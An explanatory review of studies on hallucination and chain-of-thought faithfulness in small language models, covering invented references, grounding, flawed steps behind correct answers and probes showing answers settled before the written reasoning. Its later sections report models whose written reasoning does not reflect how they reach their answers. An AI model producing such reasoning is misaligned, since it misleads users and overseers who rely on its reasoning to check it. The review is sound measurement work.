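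In the TriviaQA table, Llama 3.1 8B declined only 5% of the questions and had a hallucination rate of 74%. Its hallucination rate on the Wikipedia questions was 9%. The prompts and graders differed, but question difficulty probably explains much of the gap. A model that answers most trivia correctly will mainly miss questions on which it has partial information, and it is more likely to guess on these than to decline. An obscure Wikipedia detail may be unfamiliar enough to trigger a refusal. A hallucination rate therefore depends on the set of questions and is not a fixed property of the model.

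Longer answers are closer to written-out reasoning because one response contains many claims. Bang and colleagues asked models to write at least a paragraph on each of 250 Wikipedia topics and checked each claim against Wikipedia. The share of supported claims rose with model size, from 45% to 54% to 57% across the three sizes of Llama 3.1 and from 45% to 53% between Qwen2.5 7B and 14B. Some of the unsupported claims may have been true, since Wikipedia doesn't contain everything. When a 7- or 8-billion-parameter model writes a paragraph from memory, about half of its claims are likely to fail such a check.

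### Lacking a fact and inventing an entity

Bang and colleagues used made-up names to test whether language models describe things that do not exist. A model that describes the habitat of an invented animal makes a more basic error than one that names the wrong flautist on a real album, because it fails to recognize that there is nothing to know. The researchers recombined parts of real animal, plant, bacteria and medicine names, and had language models invent businesses, events and products. They counted any description of one of these as an error.

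The resulting error rates show no common trend with size. They were 13% for Llama 3.1 8B, 24% for the 70B version and 7% for the 405B version. For Qwen2.5 the rate fell from 49% at 7 billion parameters to 30% at 14 billion, while Gemma 2 stayed at about 40% at both 9 and 27 billion. Mistral 7B accepted 86% of the made-up names as real. The much larger GPT-4o accepted 42%, about three times the rate of the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Llama 3.3 70B accepted 41%, compared with 24% for Llama 3.1 70B. The newer version also refused real questions less often. Frequent refusals can improve a model's score on this test too. Gemma 2 declined to discuss any medicine, real or not, so it scored well on the invented ones without recognising them as invented.

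Larger models seem better at recognising the real entities they are asked about. *KGHaluBench* (2026) separates answers that show no grasp of the entity from answers that identify it but get the details wrong. Failures to grasp the entity fell from 55% in models of 8 to 32 billion parameters to 12% in larger commercial models, while errors of detail fell much less. The models also came from different developers, so the comparison can't show how much of the drop is due to size.

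Small models can invent scholarly references when asked to list them. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, had 38 models list ten references on each of 24 topics and checked them against bibliographic databases. Qwen3 8B used only 62 different first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared under every topic. Llama 3.2 1B produced nine references on political science, and eight were the same real book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. These models had learned what a reference looks like and filled in the details with common material. The prompt asked for ten references and no commentary, which left little room to abstain.

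### Separating size from what comes with it

The same experiment gives the clearest measurement of recall by size, and it includes two recent model families. Smith and colleagues scored each reference from 0 to 1 for how well its details matched a real work and how relevant that work was. In May 2026 they reported that Gemma 3 averaged 0.08 at 4 billion parameters, 0.11 at 12 billion and 0.22 at 27 billion. Qwen3, with its thinking mode off, averaged 0.05 at 8 billion, 0.23 at 14 billion and 0.29 at 32 billion. Llama averaged 0.08 at 1 billion, 0.32 at 8 billion and 0.61 at 70 billion (version 3.1). Recall improved with size in every family, as it did in all ten families tested in *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (2024).

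But Llama 3.1 8B also scored higher than Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B, so ranking these three models by parameter count would have put them in the wrong order.

Smith and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores of 16 models. With *P* for billions of parameters and *S* for the number of scholarly works on the topic, it is

score = *σ*(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19),

where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) keeps the result between 0 and 1. For an 8-billion-parameter model the curve gives 0.26 on climate change, with about 1.2 million works, and 0.04 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. The two coefficients also imply an exchange rate. Ten times as many parameters raise the score as much as about 1,600 times as many works on the topic. This agrees with the earlier conclusion that limited storage matters most for rare facts.

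Parameter count alone explained 42% of the variation in scores, and adding the topic raised this to 60%. The remaining 40% includes differences between model families, such as the choice and quality of training text. Smith and colleagues could not examine any model's training data, so *S* is only a proxy for how often a topic appeared in it. The first author co-founded the service that checked the references, which is a reason for caution. But the other four authors ran the comparison with human raters and found no case where the service had marked an invented reference as real.

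Later training changes the results too. The 2024 comparison found that models trained to follow instructions recalled less than the same models before that training. Training a small model to abstain can bring its rate of wrong answers below that of a much larger model. Altinisik and colleagues report that one such method cut Gemma 2 2B's wrong answers on TriviaQA to 13%, compared with 22% for the 9-billion-parameter model without that training, but it also lowered the small model's accuracy by 12 points.

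Even the parameter count can be misleading. Google labels the two smallest Gemma 4 models, released on 2 April 2026, E2B and E4B. Willison (2026) explains in *Gemma 4* that the E stands for "effective", because each layer has an additional table of values for every token, which the number in the name leaves out. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, but Smith and colleagues found that recall in these models followed the total number of parameters.

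To isolate the effect of size, an experimenter would have to train several models from scratch on the same text in the same order, varying only the parameter count. Using invented biographies, as Allen-Zhu and Li did, would also let the experimenter control how often each fact appears. Refusal training is harder to keep equal, because if every model learns to decline the same questions, these will include some that the larger models could have answered. Teaching each model to decline whatever it gets wrong seems fairer, even though the training examples then differ.

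The experimenter would also need to compare how often the models guess on the same questions. An ordinary hallucination rate covers only the questions a given model failed to answer correctly. Those were 41.5% of TriviaQA for Gemma 2 2B and 23% for the 9-billion-parameter model, whose missed questions were presumably more obscure. The experimenter could instead calculate both rates on the questions that neither model can answer, but this requires each model's response to every question, not just the published totals.

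## Right answers with false or unsupported steps

When a small model is given a passage that contains the answer, it doesn't need to have stored the fact. Its limited storage should therefore matter less, and most of the remaining errors should come from how it reads the passage and reasons about it. Tests that supply such a passage also let researchers compare the final answer with the steps written before it. The answer can be correct and supported by the passage even when the steps are false and unsupported.

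### Answers about a supplied passage

In February 2026, Nie and colleagues gave reasoning models of several sizes questions from five datasets (SQuAD, NewsQA, TriviaQA, Natural Questions and HotpotQA), each with a text containing the evidence. They instructed the models to use only that text. They used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to judge whether the text supported each answer. They also compared each answer with a reference answer using F1, which measures word overlap. If the reference is "Barack Obama" and the model writes "President Barack Obama", two of the model's three words match and no reference word is missing, so F1 is 0.8.

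Averaged over the five datasets, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B gave grounded answers 20 points less often than the 7-billion-parameter version, and its F1 was about 15 points lower. In the Qwen3 family, F1 was only 3.7 points lower at 1.7 billion parameters than at 8 billion, but 12.7 points lower at 0.6 billion. The smallest model's answers were also clearly less grounded.

Size explains only part of this. On NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, the articles supported 67.4% of answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 87.2% from the 7-billion-parameter one. Qwen3-1.7B reached 92.0%. Changing the model family at nearly the same size therefore made more difference than using a DeepSeek model more than four times as large. A Qwen3 model judged the answers and may have been lenient toward its own family's phrasing, so the true gap between the families could be somewhat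 smaller.

Grounding and correctness also differed in Qwen3-1.7B's results. Its F1 was highest on TriviaQA, at 78.5, where its grounding was lowest, at 85.4%. It may have answered some of the trivia questions from memory. On NewsQA its F1 was only 53.5 despite the high grounding, perhaps because many questions about a news story have several supported answers and the reference gives just one.

### Summaries by model size

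Summarising is a simpler test of grounding, because everything in a summary should come from the document. Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* covers many more model sizes. In the version of 12 August 2025, the company compared models' summaries of 831 short documents, mostly news articles, and used its own checking model, HHEM, to classify each summary as consistent or inconsistent with its document. The table gives the percentage classified as inconsistent. Qwen3 ran with its thinking mode off.

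| Family | 0.5–1B | 1.5–1.7B | 3–4B | 7–8B | 12–14B | 27–32B | 70–72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 25.2 | 15.8 | 7.0 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3 | 3.7 | 4.4 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.8 | – |
| Gemma 3 | 5.3 | – | 3.7 | – | 2.8 | 3.0 | – |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 20.7 | – | 7.9 | 5.4 | – | – | 5.0 |

In Qwen2.5 and Llama, the rate falls steeply up to about 7 billion parameters and then levels off. With 831 documents, a rate of 3% has a margin of error of about 1.2 points, so most of the differences between models above that size are too small to interpret. In the newer Qwen3 family, the rate barely changes with size. Its 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 3.7%, compared with 25.2% for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. A model of that size can evidently summarise a short news article without adding much, so the older small models' high rates were not an unavoidable result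 of their size.

These rates depend on the accuracy of the checker. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested the open version of HHEM on four sets of human-labelled summaries. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching documents for a model to answer from.) They used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of bad summaries a checker catches and the share of good ones it passes, so random guessing scores 50%. HHEM scored between 52.6% and 76.6% when it judged whole summaries. The lowest score is somewhat unfair because it comes from FaithBench, which was built from articles on which HHEM and other checkers had disagreed. Even so, none of the existing methods they tested reached an average of 78% across the four sets.

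If the leaderboard's checker flags only 2.8% of a model's summaries, it can't have wrongly flagged more than 2.8% of them, but it could have missed any number of bad ones. The true rates may therefore be well above those in the table.

Harder material raises the rates too. Vectara later replaced the documents with more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, in fields such as law, medicine and finance. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate among the leading models, at 3.3%, close to its earlier 2.9%. But OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which had scored 2.4% on the short documents, rose above 10%, as did several other large reasoning models. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports results from a stricter judge, which is given human-marked errors in other responses to the same source. Under this judge, Qwen2.5 72B has a rate of 20.7%, compared with 4.3% in the table. The judge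 and the source texts both differ, so we can't tell from these figures how much each contributes to the gap.

Some unsupported text is true and harmless, such as a correct tax rate that the passage omits. In FaithBench, annotators labelled 750 summaries by ten models and used a separate "benign" label for information that was missing from the article but supported by general knowledge. By Tamber and colleagues' counts, 84 summaries had that label, 396 had a worse one for unsupported or contradictory content, and 67 were unclear. The articles were deliberately difficult, but this evidence suggests that harmless cases are a minority.

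### Grounded answers, ungrounded chains

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its summary or short answer. For two models, Nie and colleagues also had Qwen3-32B check every sentence of the chain of thought against the NewsQA article.

| Share of responses on NewsQA (%) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer grounded | 67.4 | 92.0 |
| Every sentence of the chain grounded | 6.0 | 28.4 |
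| Every key step grounded | 39.1 | 52.9 |

One unsupported sentence is enough to fail a chain, so the 6% figure does not mean that 94% of the model's reasoning was unsupported. When the answer was correct, the judge rejected 21% of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's sentences and 8% of Qwen3-1.7B's. If each sentence has an independent 21% chance of being rejected, only 6% of 12-sentence chains will have no rejected sentences.

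The judging method may also add failures, because the judge is given only the article and one sentence, without the question or the earlier steps. Its instructions let it mark a phrase such as "Wait, I need to think" as neutral, which counts in the model's favour. But a sentence that considers a possibility in order to reject it, or that says "so it must be the second one", may look unsupported out of context.

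To find out whether the failures mattered, Nie and colleagues looked for the key steps behind each answer using perplexity, which is low when a model gives a text high probability. For a one-token answer, perplexity is 1 divided by the probability, so if masking a sentence lowers the answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.3, perplexity rises from 1.1 to 3.3. The researchers masked the sentences of the chain one at a time and picked the one whose masking raised the answer's perplexity most. They then looked for the earlier sentence whose masking most affected that one, and continued back until they reached the article.

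In 39.1% of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses, every step on this path was grounded. That is much higher than 6%, but mainly because the path is short. In chains with correct answers, the judge rejected 19.3% of the sentences on the key path, compared with 21.0% of all sentences. For Qwen3-1.7B, the figures were 7.0% and 8.3%. The sentences the answer seemed to depend on were nearly as likely to be unsupported as sentences overall, so irrelevant filler can't explain most of the failures.

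The method can miss key steps because it follows only the most influential sentence at each stage. For example, Nie and colleagues include a question about which of two films had the director who was born earlier. Answering it requires two birth dates, but a single path might contain only one of them. The method can also easily miss a fact that the chain repeats, because deleting one copy leaves the other. The true set of key steps is probably larger than the path, in which case fewer than 39% of responses would have all of them grounded.

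The table also sets a lower limit on how often this happens. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 67.4% of answers are grounded but only 39.1% of key paths are, so at least 28.3% of its responses combine a grounded answer with an ungrounded key path. For Qwen3-1.7B, the minimum is 39.1%. A better model can have more such cases because more of its answers are grounded.

None of this evidence shows that model size affects the reasoning steps. Nie and colleagues ran the sentence check on two models of nearly equal size from different families, and they report no comparable figures for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models.

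### Do unsupported steps cause errors on other questions?

Nie and colleagues argue that an unsupported step, even in a chain that reaches the right answer, shows that the model misread part of the article and will make errors when asked about that part. They tested this on chains that contained unsupported sentences but ended in a correct answer. They gave GPT-5.2 the article, the original question and the chain with the unsupported sentences marked, and had it write five new questions answerable from the article. The model under test then tried each new question five times.

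The 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave ungrounded answers 59.5% of the time on the new questions, compared with 32.6% on ordinary NewsQA questions. For Qwen3-1.7B, the rates were 48.8% and 8.0%.

However, for each chain the researchers kept only the question with the most errors out of the five, which raises the error rate even if the new questions are no harder than ordinary ones. Suppose the DeepSeek model fails every question 32.6% of the time, independently on each attempt. If it attempts each of five questions five times, it will fail the worst one on about 57% of attempts on average, which is almost the published figure. For Qwen3-1.7B, with an ordinary failure rate of 8%, the same calculation gives about 23%, so chance alone cannot explain its 48.8% rate.

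The calculation assumes that the published rates count the same attempts the researchers used to pick the questions. If they ran new attempts, luck adds nothing to the rates, although the selection would still favour the questions that were truly hardest. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the study, because the test used articles on which the model had already answered one question correctly, and its ordinary failure rate on those articles was probably lower.

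The way the questions were written might also explain Qwen3-1.7B's result. Nie and colleagues instructed GPT-5.2 to add at least one distractor to every question, make the wrong answer look obvious and require at least two steps to rule it out. The model might fail such questions whether or not it had misread anything. They report no control that applied the same instructions to sentences the article did support. Their test shows that a model that answers one question correctly can often fail a question designed to mislead it about the same article, but it is weaker evidence that the unsupported step predicted the failure.

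Both models wrote unsupported sentences about twice as often in chains that ended in a wrong answer as in chains that ended in a right one (41% of sentences against 21% for the DeepSeek model, and 20% against 8% for Qwen3-1.7B). This doesn't show that the unsupported steps caused the wrong answers, since a hard article could cause both separately. Even so, unsupported steps are a sign that the answer may be wrong.

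### False steps behind correct answers

A step can also be false when no passage is involved. Advani (January 2026) collected 10,734 reasoning chains from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which answered questions from GSM8K (school mathematics), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and ARC (multiple-choice science). About a quarter of the chains came from plain prompting, and the rest from three methods meant to improve the reasoning. Each step was scored 1, 0.5 or 0, and a chain counted as flawed if its steps averaged below 0.8. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that had a flawed chain.

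| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | All three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 45.8 | 47.0 | 61.4 | 51.4 |
| GSM8K | 44.3 | 59.2 | 62.7 | 55.4 |
| HotpotQA | 60.5 | 59.4 | 83.8 | 67.9 |
| Average | 50.2 | 55.2 | 69.3 | 58.2 |

Advani summarises this as 50 to 69% of correct answers having "fundamentally flawed reasoning". The description is too strong for what the score measures. A four-step chain with two partly flawed steps averages 0.75 and counts as flawed, although no step is wrong. Advani tried thresholds from 0.7 to 0.9 and chose 0.8 as the best balance between missed flaws and false alarms, but doesn't report how the percentages change with the threshold. They could change a lot, because a four-step chain with one wrong step would pass at 0.7, and one with a single partly flawed step would fail at 0.9.

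Because the score is an average over steps, longer chains can be less likely to fall below 0.8. If each step has a 10% chance of being marked wrong, 34% of four-step chains fall below 0.8, but only 7% of ten-step chains do. Length makes failure more likely only when the typical step scores below 0.8. This undermines Advani's suggested explanation for why Qwen2.5 7B had the most flawed chains, which is that its longer chains gave it more opportunities for error.

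By the same arithmetic, judges who wrongly reject one valid step in ten will call about a third of flawless four-step chains flawed. Advani used three language models as judges, took the majority vote, and measured their agreement on 500 steps with Fleiss' kappa. It was 0.657, on a scale where 0 means the judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 means they always agree. If chance agreement were 50%, two judges would give the same score about 83% of the time. That is respectable, but judges who agree can still share a mistake, and Advani reports no comparison with human scores.

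It is also unclear how the judges scored the steps. The main text names GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash as judges and describes a three-level score. The supplement names DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 models and gives a yes-or-no question about whether the "Context" fully and correctly supports the step. The second procedure would measure grounding rather than validity. A judge following it could reject a true step because it is absent from the context, or a sound solution to a mathematics problem because it takes a different route from the reference. The main text and supplement also differ on whether the models generated text with randomness switched off.

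The results for mathematics give another reason to doubt the level. Most ARC questions have four options, so a model with bad reasoning can guess the right one a quarter of the time, but it can hardly ever guess the number that solves a word problem. If most flaws broke the reasoning, correct answers on GSM8K should have far fewer flawed chains than correct answers on ARC. Instead, the average share of flawed chains was slightly higher on GSM8K, at 55.4% against 51.4% on ARC. Errors that cancel can also lead to a correct answer, as in the example of 15% of 80, but they must be rare. More likely, many of the flaws were small, the model corrected them later, or it had seen the problem in training. The judges may also have been too strict.

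Even if half of the flagged chains were false alarms, about 29% of correct answers would still have a flawed chain, so the study is good evidence that the problem is common. It does not show whether the problem is more common in smaller models, because all three models are about the same size, no larger model was given the same test, and the differences among the three are as large as 19 points.

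Advani also sorted 1,000 flawed steps by type. With plain prompting, 60% were calculation errors, a category that includes misapplied facts as well as wrong arithmetic. Invented information made up 25% and invalid inferences 14%. Flawed steps tended to come late in the chain. This may be because the model builds on its earlier mistakes, or because a problem's hardest operations come last.

### What a bad step costs the user

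When the final answer is right, false or unsupported steps harm only people who also use the chain of reasoning. Many people will want to use it, because checking a small model's work is the obvious way to decide whether to trust it.

Advani found that, on average, 58% of correct answers had a flawed chain of reasoning. At that rate, a reader who rejects every answer with a flawed chain to catch the wrong ones would also discard more than half of the correct ones. A less careful reader may accept a wrong answer because a plausible chain makes it look checked.

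Reusing a step carries a more direct risk. A student who learns from the faulty sum that 15% is 0.2 will calculate 15% of 250 as 50 instead of 37.5, with no second error to cancel the first. When text is reused, the risk grows with the amount copied. If a user copies five sentences from a chain with a correct answer, and failures are independent, the chance that at least one is unsupported by the article is about 69% for the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 35% for Qwen3-1.7B.

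Software can act on steps too, which is the case that worries Advani most. For example, an assistant asked to identify the supplier in a contract might name the right company, but in one of its steps give the payment term as 30 days instead of 60. A program that takes the due date from that step would schedule the payment a month early. The assistant would still get full marks on a test that grades only the supplier's name.

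## Does the answer depend on the written steps?

A false step can make an answer wrong only if the answer depends on that step. Researchers disagree about how this reliance on written steps changes with model size. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues reported that their largest models relied on written steps less than a medium-sized one did. In October 2026, Xin reported that reliance rises with size in models of up to 14 billion parameters. The two studies used different tasks and model sizes, but much of the disagreement arises because they measured different things.

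### Answering with and without a chain

Lanham and colleagues ran their four tests on a chat model with 175 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions from eight datasets. Its chains averaged four sentences. Replacing a chain with rows of dots gave no gain in accuracy over answering directly, and rewording the chain barely changed accuracy, so neither the extra tokens alone nor the phrasing seemed to explain why the chains helped.

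The effect of cutting the chain short varied widely between datasets. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, removing the whole chain changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time. The datasets ranked in almost the same order by how often a mistake planted in the chain changed the answer. Writing a chain was more useful on AQuA, where it raised the model's accuracy from 28% to 43%, than on the easiest science questions, where the model scored 96% with or without one.

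Multiple-choice questions can also hide a model's reliance on its written steps. In one AQuA question, 30% of an imaginary population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The correct answer is the share of the whole population with at least four, 7.2%. When the planted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. If it had chosen the nearest option, 7.2%, its answer would have stayed the same, and the test would not have detected that it had followed the mistake.

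Lanham and colleagues compared model sizes using only one measure, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. Running all the tests at every size would have taken too much computation, and this measure ranked the datasets much as the fuller tests did. That is evidence that the measure works for comparing tasks, but they do not report a similar check for comparing models.

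The models had between 810 million and 175 billion parameters. On seven of the eight datasets, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the largest model did. The claim that larger models rely less on their reasoning comes from this result. But on six datasets, the 13-billion-parameter model also changed its answer more often than any smaller model did. Lanham and colleagues suspect that the smaller models could not yet use a chain of thought, since writing one improved their accuracy little or not at all. Their results therefore mostly suggest that reliance rises with size among the models this report counts as small.

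They also tested addition, varying the difficulty by asking for sums of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers. Larger models more often gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought, and so did models of the same size on easier sums. Their explanation is that a model that can work out the answer directly needs the steps less.

### The same answer for other reasons

A model can give the same answer twice for reasons unrelated to its written steps. For example, a model that always picks option A will never change its answer, and one that is nearly always right will rarely change it.

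Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the size comparison with three families of open models: Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion parameters), Pythia (70 million to 2.8 billion), and FLAN-T5 with the related FLAN-UL2 (77 million to 20 billion). They found a similar decline in reliance among larger models, but it began at different sizes, about 1 billion parameters in Pythia and apparently below 7 billion in Llama 2. The FLAN-T5 results deserve less weight because the published figures for three very different sizes are identical to two decimal places on the easier ARC science questions.

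The smallest Pythia model shows how a preference for one letter distorts the measure. On the harder ARC questions, it gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought 99.6% of the time, although it got only about a quarter of them right. When the researchers reordered the options for the second attempt, agreement fell to 23%, because the model had been repeating a letter regardless of which option it labeled.

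To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues asked each model the same question twice without a chain, shuffling the options in between, and recorded how often it picked the same letter. They then divided the original same-answer rate by this same-letter rate. Before the correction, the measure was almost unrelated to accuracy, with an R² of 0.025. (R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit to the other explains.) After it, R² was 0.74, and more accurate models appeared to rely less on their chains. Bentham and colleagues concluded that the measure may capture ability more than faithfulness.

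The correction itself probably creates part of that correlation. A model that always picks A has a same-answer rate of 1 and a same-letter rate of 1, so its corrected score is 1. A model that always answers correctly also has a same-answer rate of 1, but the right answer keeps its letter about a quarter of the time when four options are shuffled, so its corrected score is about 1 ÷ 0.25, or 4. The more capable model would score higher even if neither model used its chain.

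This objection doesn't remove the doubt, though. Reordering the options between the two attempts removes the letter preference without any division, and R² was even higher with that method, at 0.86. Some of the connection is unavoidable, because if a model gets a share *p* of the questions right without a chain and a share *q* right with one, its two answers must agree on at least *p* + *q* − 1 of them. If it gets 96% right each way, agreement can't be below 92%.

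Llama 2's results on the harder ARC questions show how closely the two quantities can move together when the options are reordered:

| Llama 2 | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with a chain (%) | 54 | 65 | 77 |
| Same answer with and without a chain (%) | 52 | 63 | 75 |

A same-answer rate shows how rarely a chain changes the result. But when a model gives the same answer with and without a chain, it may still have used the written steps to reach the answer that followed them. To test whether it did, researchers have to change the steps.

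### Planting a wrong arrangement

In Xin's box task, the model writes out the positions of all four letters after every swap and gives the last arrangement as its answer, which makes the effect of a change easy to check. To test whether the model relies on these written steps, Xin replaces the last arrangement in a partial solution with one that is possible but wrong, then has the model continue from there.

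In this example with four swaps, Xin's method would replace the arrangement reached after the second swap. The letters are listed in the order of boxes 1 to 4.

| Swap | Correct chain | Chain with the planted arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A B C D | A B C D |
| Boxes 1 and 2 | B A C D | B A C D |
| Boxes 2 and 3 | B C A D | **D A B C** (planted) |
| Boxes 1 and 4 | D C A B | C A B D |
| Boxes 3 and 4 | D C B A | C A D B |

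A model that uses the planted arrangement and makes no further mistakes will answer C A D B. One that ignores it and correctly works out the order from the question will answer D C B A. Any other answer means something else went wrong. A blind guess would match C A D B about 4% of the time.

Xin gave each of 25 open models 1,800 problems with 2 to 24 swaps. Sixteen of the models were versions of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. The rest were eight OLMo 2 checkpoints, most saved partway through training, and a compressed copy of Qwen3-4B. The next table shows the results for the chat versions. Its second column gives the percentage of ordinary chains that were correct up to the point where the edit would go.

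| Model | Own steps correct (%) | Followed the edit (%) | Followed the edit when own steps were correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 22.5 | 17.8 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 93.4 | 85.4 | 86.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 96.2 | 91.3 | 91.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 88.8 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 39.6 | 26.7 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 93.7 | 85.4 | 87.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.8 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
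| Llama 3.2 1B | 14.6 | 6.7 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 28.8 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.2 | 72.5 | 75.8 |

The rate rises with size in every family. In Qwen3, it rises from 16% at 0.6 billion parameters to 97% at 14 billion in the base version, and from 18% to 100% in the chat version. Most of the increase happens between 0.6 and 4 billion. From 4 billion upward, the base and chat versions differ by less than 3 points when their own steps were correct, so the chat version's additional training seems to make little difference on this task. Xin stored the largest models with 4-bit weights, but this compression can't explain the rise, because it slightly lowered the rate in Qwen3-4B.

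Accuracy on the steps predicts the results better than model size does. Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 4B get similar shares of their own steps right, and both follow the edit 85% of the time. Across all 25 models, the correlation between step accuracy and following the edit is 0.99. Xin presents this as confirmation of Bentham and colleagues' finding, but more accurate models appeared to rely less on the chain in their experiment and more in Xin's. The two experiments are consistent only in that measures of reliance are closely tied to ability.

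### What a low score means

In the 82% of runs where Qwen3 0.6B did not give the answer that followed from the edit, it mostly failed to carry out the remaining swaps, a kind of failure that the capacity argument left out. It returned to the correct sequence in only 3% of runs, produced some other wrong sequence in 55%, and gave no readable answer in 24%. If it had ignored the planted arrangement and solved the problem from the question, it would have returned to the correct sequence more often, at least on the problems it could solve.

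Llama 3.2 3B's low score may reflect format problems more than how much it relied on the written steps. It followed the edit 29% of the time, but 54% of its outputs contained no readable answer. No model's answer contradicted its own last written step in more than about 2% of runs, and even the weakest models' readable answers usually agreed with that step. Models of different sizes differed mainly in whether each arrangement followed from the one before it.

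A model that can't track the boxes can't carry an edit forward. Xin tries to allow for this by counting only problems on which the model's own steps were correct up to the edit (last column of the table). Among the 12 models that got at least half of these partial chains right, the rank correlation between size and following the edit is still 0.80, where 1 would mean that the two orderings match exactly. Xin concludes that small models rely less on their steps even when those steps are right.

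That conclusion seems too strong, because the control covers only the steps before the edit. To follow the edit, a model must also get every later swap right. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Take the error rates per swap implied by the models' scores on 24-swap problems, and suppose that the edits were spread evenly along the chains. A model that relied completely on the planted arrangement, and made only its ordinary swap errors afterwards, would then get these scores:

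| Qwen3 chat model | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected with complete reliance (%) | 84 | 96 | 92 | 99.9 |
| Measured by Xin (%) | 85 | 91 | 94 | 99.6 |

Ordinary swap errors can explain most of the differences between these four sizes. The calculation fits Llama 3.1 8B less well, predicting 83% where Xin measured about 73%, but 13% of that model's outputs were unreadable. It can't be applied to the smallest models, which score no better than chance on 24 swaps. Xin's experiment is good evidence that models able to do this task rely almost completely on the written arrangements, but much weaker evidence that the larger of these models rely on them more.

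The result also comes from a single task with one kind of edit, in a preprint by an independent researcher. The prompts require a fixed line for every swap and an answer that repeats the last line, which encourages a model to continue from whatever the previous line contains. Qwen3's thinking mode was off, so the experiment doesn't show how a small reasoning model would treat a planted error in one of its long reasoning chains.

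### Recovering from an arithmetic slip

Larger models seem to depend less on false steps in school mathematics. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the beginning of a solution to a GSM8K word problem, either intact or with a planted fault, and compared how often each model reached the right answer. They tested five kinds of fault on 100 problems each.

In one problem, Mona joins nine groups of players in a video game, each with four other people, and meets three of those people a second time. To find how many different people she played with, a correct solution multiplies 9 by 4 to get 36 and subtracts 3 to get 33. The version with a planted error gives 9 × 4 as 15. A model that continues from 15 will answer 12, while one that redoes the multiplication can still reach 33.

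Errors of this kind reduced small models' accuracy by 50 to 60%, but the loss was much smaller in larger models. Removing some of the steps and asking for the answer directly reduced small models' accuracy by only about 10%, as did placing a false statement attributed to the problem's author beside the correct equation. Adding irrelevant sentences reduced accuracy by 0 to 6%.

With 100 problems per fault, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the smaller losses are uncertain. The models also come from different developers, and Aravindan and Kejriwal had to estimate the sizes of several commercial ones. Only four of the models have a published size of 8 billion parameters or less. The drop of 50 to 60% is still too large to be noise, and it shows that small models often build on a false calculation that contradicts the question.

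This seems to conflict with Xin's finding that larger models follow planted errors more often. But a model that recovers from an error may still have used its written steps. Aravindan and Kejriwal count the right answer as a success, while Xin counts the answer that follows from the error as reliance. A model that uses its steps and also checks them would do well on Aravindan and Kejriwal's test and show less reliance on Xin's.

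### Answers that appear before the reasoning

Another approach is to look inside the model for signs that it has settled on an answer before it finishes writing. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, which are small classifiers that take the model's activations (the numbers its layers compute for each token) and predict which option it will eventually choose. The researchers also cut chains short and forced an immediate answer, much as Lanham and colleagues had done. For comparison, another language model read each partial chain and named an option only if the text already pointed to one.

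They first studied two large reasoning models, including the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. On MMLU-Redux, a broad set of exam questions that mostly require recall, the probe could often identify R1's final answer near the start of the chain, well before the text revealed it. When one question asked R1 to explain the term "New World Order", the probe was more than 90% confident of R1's final choice before any reasoning appeared, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe and the reader of the text improved at almost the same pace, so the answers there seemed to depend more on the written reasoning.

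To study the effect of model size, Boppana and colleagues ran the same analysis on four student models distilled from R1. The table shows how accurately the best probe predicted each student's final answer on MMLU-Redux, averaged over all positions in the chain. Random guessing would give about 25%.

| Student | 1.5B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy (%) | 55 | 64 | 72 | 73 |

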